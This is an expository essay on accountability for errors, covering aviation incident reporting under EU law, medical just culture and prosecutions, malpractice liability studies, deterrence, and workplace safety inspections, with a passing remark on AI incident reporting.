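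European Union Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others to report listed types of serious incident within 72 hours. Organisations must also accept voluntary reports about anything else. Employers may not penalise staff because of what they report. Governments must not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they know about only from the report, unless national criminal law provides otherwise. The protection ends if someone wilfully broke the rules, or seriously disregarded an obvious risk and fell far short of the care the job plainly required. Employers must write internal rules on just culture after consulting staff, and each country must have a body to which staff can complain. Governments that want AI developers to report incidents have to make similar choices about who receives the reports and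 what they may do with them.

### Reports and accidents

People in aviation often credit these schemes with part of the industry's excellent safety record. The schemes have produced many reports. Denmark made confidential reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers in 2001 and protected them from punishment for most errors they reported. The country's air traffic control company said it received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft passing too close to each other rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

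The threefold rise in Danish reports doesn't show that flying became three times as dangerous, and a fall wouldn't prove that it had become safer. Suppose an airline has 1,000 incidents a year and staff report 10% of them. If incidents fall to 800 and staff begin to report 25%, the number of reports doubles from 100 to 200, even though the airline is safer. NASA warns users of its database not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens.

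As with pilots' training, nobody knows how the NASA reporting scheme affected accidents, because all US pilots could use it from the start and other things changed at the same time. Soon after the TWA crash, for example, the FAA began to require airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The fall in such crashes could be due to the device rather than to error reporting.

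Still, the reports are probably of some use. If United's warning had reached the TWA crew, they would have had a good chance of avoiding the mountain. But reports help only if somebody acts on them. If a hospital collects 10,000 reports a year and reads 500, most of them only add to its nurses' paperwork.

### Penalties for ignoring proven rules

Medicine borrowed the idea of just culture largely from aviation. By 2009, some of its leading supporters had begun to think that hospitals were using it to avoid confronting doctors who broke simple rules. Robert Wachter, a hospital physician in San Francisco, and Peter Pronovost, who had led the Michigan programme, argued this in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety*. Their main example was hand washing, which staff at most hospitals did only 30% to 70% of the times they should have, years after everyone had learned why it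 matters.

Wachter and Pronovost proposed penalties for people who repeatedly ignore a rule, but not for slips. The rule must address an important problem and have good evidence behind it. Before penalizing anyone, the hospital must have taught the rule, made it easy to follow, and set up a fair way of checking. A doctor who still habitually failed to wash his hands after a warning would lose the right to treat patients for a week.

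The economic model of care supports holding doctors accountable for washing their hands. When a patient catches an infection, nobody can tell which of the twenty people who touched her was responsible. So a doctor who doesn't wash his hands bears almost none of the loss he causes, and may not feel guilty, because he never finds out. For the same reason, the patient can't sue him. But someone can see whether he washes his hands, so a hospital can hold him accountable for that.

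Sidney Dekker and Thomas Hugh, a surgeon, replied in a 2010 letter to the same journal, defending the system approach and opposing the turn to individual penalties. Dekker has long argued that when many people break a rule, the useful question is why breaking it makes sense to them. Nurses may skip hand washing because they don't have time for it. If a nurse has 100 occasions to clean her hands in a shift and each takes 20 seconds, she needs 33 minutes, and someone has to look after her patients in the meantime. A penalty would put pressure on her to find that time without making any available.

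But Wachter and Pronovost had already accepted that a hospital must make the rule workable before it punishes anyone. So the disagreement is about what to do with people who still don't comply, and whether a hospital can be trusted to judge that it has done its part. Dekker's doubts about who draws the line apply here, since the managers who judge whether the sinks are close enough to the beds would have to pay for moving them. Hospitals may also find it easier to suspend a junior nurse than a surgeon who brings in a lot of money.

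Neither side had a trial of suspensions to cite. The Michigan programme offers some support to both. Nurses could stop a senior doctor mid-procedure, which is a consequence for breaking a rule, and infections fell. But the programme first supplied the cart and the chlorhexidine, and relied far more on persuasion than on threats. A hospital could start by supplying equipment and persuading staff, and keep Wachter and Pronovost's penalties for the few who don't respond.

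### RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017, doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ordered a sedative, Versed, for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. Her nurse, RaDonda Vaught, typed "VE" into an electronic medicine cabinet. The sedative did not come up, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. Vaught used the override and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She injected it and left. Murphey stopped breathing and died the next day.

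Vaught told her colleagues what she had done as soon as she realised. The hospital dismissed her. It settled with the family but didn't report the error to the state, as it should have. Federal inspectors learned of the error from an anonymous tip in 2018. Prosecutors charged Vaught in 2019. In March 2022, a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge gave her three years' probation. She had already lost her nursing licence.

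Her supporters pointed out that nurses at the hospital often used the override, partly because of problems with a new computer system. The prosecution noted that she had missed a series of warnings. Vecuronium is a powder that nurses must mix with liquid, while the sedative comes as a liquid, and the vial's cap had a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. She also did not stay to monitor the patient.

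Both sides had a point. Many nurses could have chosen the wrong drug from the screen, but far fewer would have mixed and injected it without reading the label. Even if Vaught deserved punishment, convicting her did not change the drug cabinets in other hospitals. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient safety charity, has urged hospitals to make staff type at least five letters of a drug's name before an override, which would have been enough to distinguish Versed ("VERSE") from vecuronium ("VECUR").

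### Hadiza Bawa-Garba

Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in England in February 2011. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, treated him on the day he died. She had recently returned from maternity leave and was covering for absent colleagues, her consultant was away teaching for much of the day, and a computer failure delayed his test results. She also made serious errors. She did not recognise how ill he was or act quickly enough on his results, and when his heart stopped she briefly halted the resuscitation because she mistook him for another child.

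A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015, and she received a suspended sentence. A medical tribunal suspended her for a year. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, thought this too lenient and persuaded the High Court to strike her off the medical register in January 2018. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August, and she later returned to practice.

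Many British doctors were alarmed by reports that prosecutors had used notes she had written to help her learn from her mistakes. The Medical Protection Society, which had supported her defence, said the jury never saw the notes from her training record. But even if the reports were false, doctors who believed them had reason to stop writing honestly about their errors.

### Whether punishment silences people

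Critics of both prosecutions warned that the cases would make staff hide their errors. The argument is plausible, and a small change in reporting could matter a great deal. Suppose a confusing medicine cabinet leads to 10 near misses a year across a group of hospitals, and the safety team notices the pattern once it has three reports. If nurses report 30% of near misses, the team has a 62% chance of getting three reports within the year. If fear cuts reporting to 10%, the chance falls to 7%.

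Nobody has good evidence on how large the fall in reporting is. In surveys, doctors and nurses often name fear of blame as a reason for not reporting, and some said after the trials that they would be less open. But people are poor at predicting their own behaviour, and those with strong feelings about a case are more likely to answer a survey about it. In Denmark, reports rose enormously after the country offered protection, but this is a before-and-after comparison in one small profession. Denmark also made reporting compulsory, so protection can't explain the whole rise.

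The two cases are weak evidence. Neither prosecution began with a confidential error report. Vaught spoke up at once, before she had any reason to expect a criminal charge. Her case shows that honesty didn't protect her, but it doesn't show how many others have since kept quiet. The hospital had already failed to report the death more than a year before prosecutors charged anyone. It had its reputation and a possible lawsuit to think about, and immunity for nurses would not have removed either concern.

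Hospitals could run a better test by searching a random sample of patients' records for errors and calculating what share of those errors staff had reported. If, after a prosecution, that share fell in the states or regions where the case was in the news but held steady elsewhere, the critics would have much stronger support. The total number of reports can't settle the question, because it would fall whether nurses had become frightened or more careful.

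## Suing, disciplining and prosecuting individuals

The threat of a penalty may lead people to hide their errors, but it may also lead them to make fewer. Medical malpractice is the best-studied case because American states have repeatedly changed their rules on lawsuits, and researchers can compare patients before and after a change. There is much less evidence on professional discipline, and almost none on prosecution.

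### What a patient must prove

Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, set out four things that an American patient must show to win a malpractice case:

- The doctor had a duty to treat her.
- The doctor fell short of professional standards.
- This failure caused an injury.
- The injury led to a loss that a court can put right, usually with money.

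If a nurse gave a child ten times the prescribed morphine and the child stopped breathing, the parents could easily show the first two, but they might have to argue about whether the morphine or an illness was the cause. If the child went home well two days later, there would be little loss to compensate. American malpractice lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so the parents might not find one willing to take the case. A nurse can also be careless for years without injuring anyone, and then no one has grounds to sue.

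Doctors also largely set their own legal standard, because courts have generally asked whether a doctor did what doctors customarily do, as Frakes and Jena (2014) explain in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* A doctor who shares a bad habit with most of her colleagues is therefore fairly safe from liability, and larger awards would give her little extra reason to drop it.

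### How few negligent injuries lead to a claim

Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, took a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalised in New York in 1984. They matched the patients' medical records with state records of malpractice claims, and compared the claims with doctors' judgements of whether negligent care had injured each patient. Only 1.53% of the negligent injuries led to a claim. That figure is based on eight claims, so the true share could easily have been half or twice as large.

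Localio and colleagues estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims statewide, or 7.6 negligent injuries per claim. This ratio greatly overstates how often negligent injuries led to claims, because most claims came from patients whose care the reviewers had not judged negligent. If 1.53% of negligent injuries led to claims, those injuries accounted for only about 416 of the 3,570 claims.

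The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* gives similar figures for the 51 claims in the sample. The reviewers found a negligent injury in nine and no injury in 26. The Doctors Company sells malpractice insurance, so it has an interest in portraying claims as unfounded. The reviewers could also have missed negligence that nobody wrote down.

But patients with a negligent injury were about 13 times as likely to make a claim as patients without one. New York's hospitals discharged about 2.7 million patients that year, so roughly 0.12% of those without a negligent injury made a claim. A claim is therefore some evidence that a doctor was careless, but we can infer very little from the absence of one.

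Delay weakens the signal further. A malpractice case often takes several years to resolve, and by then the doctor may have treated thousands more patients the same way or moved to another hospital.

### What one negligent injury costs the doctor

In the economic model of care, people take more care when they bear a larger share of the harm they cause. To estimate roughly how large a doctor's share is, suppose that her negligence causes a loss of $500,000. The chance that the patient claims is 1.53%. According to a 2015 Jotwell review by the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, one in six valid claims receives no payment, so the chance that this injury leads to a payment is about 1.3%.

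Her insurer will normally pay. Engstrom says a doctor's premium doesn't usually depend on her own record, so she won't pay much more the following year. But she still has to spend time with lawyers and endure the worry and embarrassment. Suppose she would pay $50,000 to avoid all that, and that in one of every 50 paid claims she has to pay $100,000 herself.

| | Chance | Cost to her if it happens | Expected cost |
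|---|---|---|---|
| A claim costs her time, worry and reputation | 1.53% | $50,000 | $765 |
| She has to pay part of the award herself | 0.0255% | $100,000 | about $25 |
| Total | | | about $790 |

Her share of the $500,000 loss is about 0.16%. In Shavell's numerical example, a person had to bear more than 60% of the loss before moderate care was worthwhile. The two dollar figures are guesses, but only very large errors in them would change the conclusion. If patients claimed ten times as often and she would pay $200,000 to avoid a claim, her share would still be only about 6%.

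Suppose five extra minutes with each patient would prevent one such injury per 1,000 patients. Those minutes would save each patient an average of $500 and the doctor 79 cents. If she takes the time, it is probably for reasons other than the law. Shavell's remedy for unclaimed injuries is to divide the harm by the chance of having to pay, which here would mean an award of about $39 million. No doctor could pay that, and an insurer that covered it would again remove most of the incentive to take care.

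Doctors don't do this calculation, and many probably overestimate their chance of being sued. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a survey in which 31% of American physicians had been sued for malpractice at some point in their careers. But fear of a lawsuit improves care only if doctors think good care will protect them.

### Thirty-seven studies of liability and quality

Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies of whether patients get better care where doctors face more liability. Some of the studies measured liability by the number of claims or the price of insurance, and others by changes in state law. Many looked at more than one outcome:

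| Outcome | Studies | No association | Some evidence of an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births, including injuries to babies | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths among other patients | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures of safety and quality | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues could only describe and count the studies, because they were too different to combine into one estimate. Counting gives a small study that could not have detected an effect the same weight as a large one that ruled it out.

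In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published with the review, Sage and Underhill accept its conclusion about the existing system but object to pooling such different studies. Some of the studies examined legal changes so subtle that doctors may not have known about them. For instance, some states let defendants pay large awards in instalments. Few doctors would hear of that, let alone treat patients differently because of it. If ten studies of minor changes find no effect and two studies of major changes find one, counting the results suggests that liability doesn't matter, but the better conclusion is that doctors don't respond to changes they don't notice.

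Worse care may also cause more lawsuits. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of liability included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance, all of which go up when doctors are more careless. Suppose one state's hospitals start with 20% more negligent injuries than its neighbour's, and frequent lawsuits then prevent a tenth of them. The state will still have 8% more than its neighbour. A researcher who compares the two will find that the state with more lawsuits has worse care, even though the lawsuits reduced injuries.

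Sage and Underhill would rather hold hospitals liable than doctors, and they do not conclude that suing doctors works. They doubt that lack of motivation is the root cause of most errors, and they worry that the threat of a lawsuit could weaken better motives, such as pride in the work.

### Patients who could not sue

Most of these studies compare more liability with less. Frakes and Gruber found patients who had no right to sue at all. The US Military Health System covers members of the armed forces and their families. Under the law at the time, whether a patient could sue for malpractice depended on who she was and where she was treated:

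| | Military hospital | Civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Could not sue | Could sue |
| Family member or retired | Could sue | Could sue |

Military hospitals differ from civilian ones in ways other than immunity, so comparing the two for active-duty patients alone would be misleading. Frakes and Gruber measured those other differences using families and retired personnel, who could sue in either place. Suppose that care in military hospitals costs 8% less than in civilian ones for active-duty patients, and 3% less for everyone else. The 3% can't be due to immunity, so the effect of immunity is the remaining 5%.

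They also used the closure of several military hospitals between 2003 and 2013. When a base lost its hospital, many of its active-duty patients had to go to civilian hospitals, where they gained the right to sue. Because these patients hadn't chosen to move, those who were sicker or wanted more tests were less likely to end up in one group.

Both methods gave about the same answer, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). When patients could not sue, spending on their inpatient care was about 5% lower and they had 22% less diagnostic testing. Researchers found no evidence that these patients were more likely to die or to return to hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, call the spending result "suggestive evidence".

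This is the most direct evidence that some of the care that doctors provide because they could be sued has no measurable benefit for patients. But fewer than one in 200 of the patients died within 90 days, so even a study this large could miss a small rise in deaths. Many of the patients were also young and fit, which made them more likely than older patients to survive a missed diagnosis. Military doctors are more often salaried than other American doctors, so they have less to gain from ordering tests.

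The military doctors in the study were still accountable in other ways, because they answered to a commanding officer and could lose their licences. The same doctor may also treat a soldier, who can't sue, and his wife, who can. If the doctor treats both the same way out of habit, the study will have underestimated the effect of liability.

### Defensive practice

In surveys, most doctors say they sometimes practise defensively, for example by ordering scans patients don't need or refusing risky operations that would probably help. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of American neurosurgeons, 72% said they ordered scans purely to protect themselves. In *The practice of defensive medicine among hospital doctors in the United Kingdom*, 55% admitted making unnecessary referrals, and 21% said they avoided high-risk procedures.

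Interviews suggest that treatment changes less than these numbers imply. *Defensive healthcare practice* (Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 studies in which researchers talked to doctors, midwives and nurses, mostly outside the United States. Many clinicians said that defensive practice was everywhere, but few could name a treatment they had given for that reason, apart from caesarean sections. The change they mentioned most often was writing more notes. Few described a lawsuit or complaint of their own. They described a general fear, which came partly from stories about other people and was worse when they thought their colleagues or managers would not support them.

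Defensive decisions are also hard to identify. A doctor who orders a scan with a 1% chance of finding a tumour may be afraid of a lawsuit, of missing the tumour, or of both. The scan would look much the same in a study of costs whatever her reason, and she may not be sure of the reason herself.

A few studies avoid this problem by looking at what doctors do rather than what they say. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that in states with more malpractice claims, emergency departments admitted more low-risk patients with chest pain. But claims and admissions both fell between 2008 and 2017, so some of the association could come from two unrelated trends. The best estimate is still the 5% from the military hospitals. That is a lot of money in a system as expensive as America's, but it doesn't support the idea that fear of lawsuits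 drives most medical decisions.

### Capping awards and raising the standard

Many American states cap what a jury can award for pain and suffering. If liability makes doctors careful, care should get worse after a state introduces a cap. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospital did become more common.

The Jotwell review describes an earlier version of the study. Zabinski and Black compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 that did not. Reported injuries in the five states rose by 10% to 15% relative to the others, across many kinds of injury, but deaths did not rise. The rise in injuries was gradual, which could explain why studies of only the first year or two had missed it.

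Five states is a small sample, and something else may have changed in them, as Zabinski and Black acknowledge. The injury counts also came from billing records, and staff who are less afraid of lawsuits may record more of the injuries that happen. The count would then rise even if patients were no less safe. Nobody has ruled this out, and it would fit with the lack of any change in deaths, which are much harder to leave out of the records.

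Frakes and Jena used records from 1979 to 2005, which cover many more states that adopted caps. They found no significant change in any of five measures of poor care, including injuries to mothers in childbirth and deaths from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes. Their estimates make rises of more than about 7% unlikely. The two studies used different measures, so both could be right, but together they suggest the effect of a cap is modest at most.

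Frakes and Jena then looked at a change in what courts expected of doctors. Many states used to judge a doctor by what other doctors in the same area did, so poor care was acceptable in court if it was the local norm. About 14 states replaced this rule with a national standard during the study period.

In states where care had been worse than average, deaths from the selected conditions then fell by 8% to 9%, and preventable complications of childbirth fell by about 40%. In states where care had been better than average, the new rule arguably let doctors do less, but there was no clear sign that they did.

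A fall of 40% seems too large for a legal rule that many doctors had probably never read. Places with unusually bad results also tend to move closer to the average anyway. But the improvement appeared only after the rule changed. In the published version, Frakes and Jena (2016) conclude more cautiously that quality "may improve" when courts expect more.

If the result is even partly right, it matters for designing penalties. A cap on damages limits how much a careless doctor's insurer pays, but doesn't change what she has to do to avoid being careless. She learns from a national standard that doctors elsewhere do something she doesn't. She may then change because she fears a lawsuit, or because she now knows a better way to treat her patients, in which case the law has had the same effect as training.

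Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on limiting malpractice lawsuits. They conclude that caps on awards for pain and suffering generally reduce the risk of claims and the use of medical services, and increase the number of doctors, without worsening patients' outcomes. The evidence was mixed on diagnostic tests, the standard example of defensive practice. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and the Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members would benefit from fewer lawsuits, paid for the work.

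They also point out that most of the measures used in this literature leave out whether injured patients are compensated. If a state abolished malpractice liability, doctors would stop practising defensively and more of them might move there, so the policy would do well on those measures even though injured patients would get nothing. A family may have a good reason to sue even if the lawsuit doesn't make anyone more careful, such as needing money for an injured child's care or wanting to find out what happened.

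The threat of a lawsuit seems to have little effect on the safety of care at the levels of liability American doctors face, though Zabinski and Black's study is serious evidence to the contrary. Research on drivers hasn't settled the matter either. According to Engstrom, some researchers found that road deaths rose markedly when New Zealand and Quebec stopped drivers from suing one another, while others who used data from American states found no effect.

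### How anaesthesia became safer

Supporters of malpractice lawsuits often cite anaesthesia. In the early 1980s, American anaesthetists paid some of the highest insurance premiums in medicine, because their accidents were rare but often killed patients or left them with brain damage. Harvard's teaching hospitals had their own insurer, which wanted to know why anaesthesia was costing so much. In 1985 the hospitals set minimum standards for monitoring patients during operations, and in 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national ones. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout and keep checking the patient's breathing, circulation and oxygen.

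In the mid-1980s, the society also began to study insurers' files on closed malpractice claims, which covered hundreds of accidents when any one hospital had too few to learn from. The largest group of accidents involved breathing. Typically, an anaesthetist had put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe, or the patient had got too little air, and nobody noticed in time. Many of these accidents looked preventable with better monitoring. From 1990 the society required a pulse oximeter, a clip on the finger that shows how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Some insurers gave discounts to anaesthetists who used the new monitors.

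In anaesthesia, lawsuits produced a record of mistakes that nobody else had. Lawsuits may also reveal mistakes in hospitals. The Incidental Economist discusses a study by Schwartz of hospitals that use malpractice claims to find safety problems, but notes that it relied on interviews with hospital risk managers, who may overestimate how useful the claims are. According to Hyman and Silver's *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S*, people who work on patient safety usually believe that lawsuits hold back improvement because they encourage doctors to hide mistakes.

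Liability doesn't fully explain why anaesthesia became safer. In 1978 Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer in Boston, published a study of anaesthetic errors and near misses based on interviews rather than lawsuits. Practical pulse oximeters came on the market only in the early 1980s, so anaesthetists could hardly have made them routine before then, however high their premiums. A national television programme about anaesthetic deaths embarrassed the profession in 1982. British anaesthetists, who faced far fewer lawsuits, published similar recommendations in 1988. High premiums also weren't enough by themselves, since obstetricians and neurosurgeons paid them without comparable success.

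It isn't certain that the monitors made anaesthesia safer. In 2006 Cheney and colleagues, who ran the study of insurers' files, reported that the share of claims involving death or brain damage had fallen steadily since 1975. The fall began long before the new monitors were common and did not speed up when they arrived. In a Danish trial with 20,802 patients, reported by Moller and colleagues in 1993, pulse oximeters helped staff spot many more episodes of low oxygen, but patients had no fewer complications or deaths. The trial was too small to settle the matter, because if the monitors prevented one death in 10,000 operations, the expected difference would be about one death.

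Liability probably made anaesthetists act sooner and gave them better information. An anaesthetist's premium depended mainly on her specialty rather than her own record, so she had little to lose by being careless, but all anaesthetists paid for the accidents of the whole specialty. This gave them a shared reason to prevent accidents, and their professional society could set rules for everyone. They also had a cheap device that dealt with a common cause of the worst accidents. High premiums are unlikely to do as much in a profession without these advantages.

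### Certainty and severity

A legislature that wants people to take more care can make penalties harsher or harder to escape. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research on crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. He found good evidence that putting police where crimes are frequent prevents some of them, but little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences does.

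In the simplest economic model, this shouldn't happen. Suppose a hospital could penalize a doctor for skipping safety checks in one of two ways. Under the first, an observer sees one skipped check in ten, and the hospital fines her $50 each time. Under the second, one skipped check in 10,000 leads to a lawsuit that costs her $50,000. The expected penalty is $5 per skipped check in both cases. But if she skips 200 checks a year, she will pay about 20 fines annually and face a lawsuit about once in 50 years. She will soon learn from the fines what skipping a check costs. She will probably retire without ever being sued, and unless she is sued, she has good reason to think that her habit is harmless.

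Nagin's evidence is about burglars and drunk drivers rather than doctors, and most medical errors are not choices, but his findings probably still apply to rules that people knowingly break. In the Michigan programme to prevent catheter infections, a nurse stopped any doctor who skipped a step, so the penalty was almost certain, though it was only a moment's embarrassment. Under malpractice law, the penalty is very large but almost never imposed.

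### Professional discipline and prosecution

A regulator can warn a doctor or nurse, order retraining, restrict what she does, or take away her licence. Discipline has advantages over a lawsuit. An insurer can pay damages on her behalf, but she bears the loss of her licence herself. A regulator can also act on a colleague's complaint, without waiting for an injured patient to sue. And it can stop a dangerous person from working, which protects patients even if the threat of discipline deters nobody.

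That last benefit depends on finding the right people. According to the earlier figures on repeat claims, removing the 1% of physicians with the worst records would have prevented less than 10% of later claims. Discipline is better suited to dealing with a doctor who comes to work drunk or keeps ignoring warnings than to reducing the general rate of error.

Little good evidence exists on how discipline affects the people who go through it. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* found 18 studies of attempts to put things right after complaints, lawsuits or reports to regulators. Fourteen compared results before and after, with no control group. Regulators usually step in after a doctor has had an unusually bad period, so many doctors would improve even if the regulator did nothing. Only three studies dealt with retraining doctors whose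 performance had caused concern.

Discipline also frightens people who have done nothing wrong. Some of the midwives in the studies that Lorenc and colleagues reviewed said that fear of losing their registration kept them from practising as they thought they should. But in a Danish study where every family doctor had been involved in a complaint, complaints did not seem to have changed their practice much, perhaps because the doctors thought most of them were unjustified.

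Prosecution is the most severe response, and its effect on safety is the least certain. Cases like those of RaDonda Vaught and Hadiza Bawa-Garba are so rare that no study could measure whether they prevent deaths, and another nurse who picks up the wrong vial will not be thinking about either of them. A prosecutor may still think that someone who knowingly took a terrible risk deserves punishment, but hospitals and governments can't rely on prosecution to reduce deaths.

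### When answering to someone improves judgement

Psychologists have studied accountability on a smaller scale, usually by telling people in an experiment that they will have to justify their decisions. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research and found that accountability can make people's judgement better, worse or no different. People are most likely to think carefully and question their own reasoning if they learn that they will have to justify themselves before they make up their minds, and if the person they answer to:

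- has views they don't know
- wants an accurate judgement
- cares about how they reached it, rather than about a particular outcome
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

People tend to tell an audience what they know it wants to hear, and to look for reasons why they were right once they have committed themselves.

A malpractice trial meets few of these conditions. A doctor knows in advance that she may have to justify herself, but she has a good idea of what will look bad in court, so she can order extra scans and write extra notes instead of thinking harder about the patient. The trial happens only if the outcome was bad, so jurors are prone to outcome bias. They are not doctors, and they hear from experts the two sides have chosen and paid. By the time of the trial, the doctor has had years to convince herself that she did nothing wrong.

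Most of the experiments involved students making judgements with little at stake, so they can't show how a surgeon will behave over a career. The condition about outcomes also has exceptions. In the forecasting tournament, for example, people who were held accountable for their accuracy did best.

A hospital can meet the conditions much more easily than a court can. Every month, it could pick ten of each doctor's cases at random, including cases that went well, and have her explain her decisions to two experienced colleagues who don't yet know what happened to the patients. She couldn't guess which cases the hospital would pick or which treatment her colleagues would have preferred, so her best preparation would be to make decisions she could defend. If each discussion took 15 minutes, she would spend two and a half hours a month on them, and her colleagues would spend five hours between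 them.

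## Holding managers and firms answerable

Malpractice suits, disciplinary hearings and prosecutions usually target the person who treated the patient, who is easy to identify but often isn't the one who could have prevented the harm most easily. Suppose a drawer holds two strengths of morphine, and nurses go to it 5,000 times a year. Spending an extra minute checking the label each time would take 83 hours a year, and tired nurses would still make some slips. A manager could move one of the strengths to another cupboard in an afternoon. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which in this case is the manager or the hospital.

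A duty on the hospital also leaves it free to choose the remedy, while the nurse can do little except be more careful.

Managers make a firm's decisions, and what is bad for the firm can be good for them. For example, an executive might save $10 million this year by skipping a test that has a 1 in 50 chance of catching a flaw that would cause $2 billion of harm in five years. Skipping the test then has an expected cost of $40 million, so a firm that must pay for the harm should run it. But the executive's bonus depends on this year's profit, and she may have left by the time anything goes wrong. Placing a legal duty on her personally is meant to give her the same reason to run the test as the firm has.

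### Safety inspections and press releases

Some of the best evidence on duties that fall on firms comes from workplace safety. It is hard to tell what inspections achieve, because inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they visit differ from the rest to begin with. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) gives this as a likely reason why earlier studies disagreed. (OSHA is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration.)

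California's inspectors choose some workplaces in high-injury industries at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The published confidence intervals appear to be in logarithms, which convert to reductions of about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs.

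Workplaces were chosen for inspection at random, but the researchers couldn't find out which others had been in the draw but not selected. They instead formed a comparison group by matching workplaces on industry, region and other characteristics. The US Department of Labor therefore rates the evidence as moderate, though it notes that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

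Between 2001 and 2010, a federal programme randomly chose which of 13,251 workplaces to inspect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, reports that serious injuries fell by 3% at the chosen workplaces, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. It estimates that each inspection prevented 0.8 serious injuries over four years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a higher estimate of 2.4 over five years, a fall of 9%. Part of the difference probably arises because inspectors later visited 24% of the workplaces that had not been chosen, which the summary's estimate doesn't adjust for. Each inspection cost the agency about $3,400, or between $1,400 and $4,300 per serious injury prevented, excluding employers' spending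 on repairs.

Either way, this is better evidence than anyone has for the effect of safety training on injuries. Fines probably don't account for most of the benefit. The average penalty was $4,600 in the inspections covered by IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?* If a guard for a dangerous machine costs $20,000, an employer who thinks only about fines will pay them rather than buy the guard. Inspectors also point out hazards and order employers to fix them, so some of the benefit may come from what employers learn.

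Publicity can reduce violations at workplaces that no inspector visits. In 2009 OSHA began to issue a press release when a penalty passed a threshold, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares what happened at nearby workplaces after penalties just above and just below the threshold, the method Dee and Wyckoff used with teachers' scores in Washington. Each release reduced violations by 73% at workplaces in the same industry within about three miles, according to the American Economic Association's research summary, also titled *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Injuries also fell. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 inspections to reduce violations as much.

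The 73% figure is less certain than it looks. In the appendix to *Regulation by Shaming*, workplaces near violators just below the threshold averaged 2.29 violations. Those near violators just above it averaged 0.43 fewer, with a standard error of 0.25, so the difference is compatible with no effect. The estimated effect of a press release is larger than this difference because OSHA didn't issue one for every penalty above the threshold. The estimate for violations 6 to 12 months later is more convincing, at 0.70 fewer with a standard error of 0.23.

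Employers improved only where unions were strong. Johnson thinks these employers were trying to avoid costly demands from their own workers, who could use a news story about a neighbouring employer as leverage. A regulator that relies on publicity should therefore consider who will read the news and what those readers can do about it.

### Laws, penalties and combinations

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of what prevents corporate lawbreaking in general, including pollution, price-fixing and fraud. Neither laws alone nor punishments alone had a significant effect on companies. Regulatory policies such as inspections had a significant effect, but it varied with the type of study. Only combinations of measures consistently reduced offending.

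It is tempting to conclude that combinations work and punishment doesn't. An earlier version of the review shows why that goes too far. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, measured effects on companies as correlations, where a positive number means less offending:

| | Estimates pooled | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment alone | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
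| Several measures together | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

The combined measures have a statistically significant effect and punishment alone does not, but the two intervals overlap almost completely, so these data can't show that one is better than the other. Both effects are also small, since a correlation of 0.114 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending.

Most of the studies compared companies at a single point in time. The worst offenders attract the most penalties, as with malpractice lawsuits, so punishment can look useless in these comparisons even if it works. Other flaws bias the results toward finding deterrence, as the weaker designs tended to find more of it. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Justice Department rating based on the 2014 review, calls these strategies "ineffective", which is too strong for evidence of this quality. A fairer conclusion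 is that nobody has measured the effect well. The studies of workplace safety had much better designs, and in those, inspections and publicity had effects.

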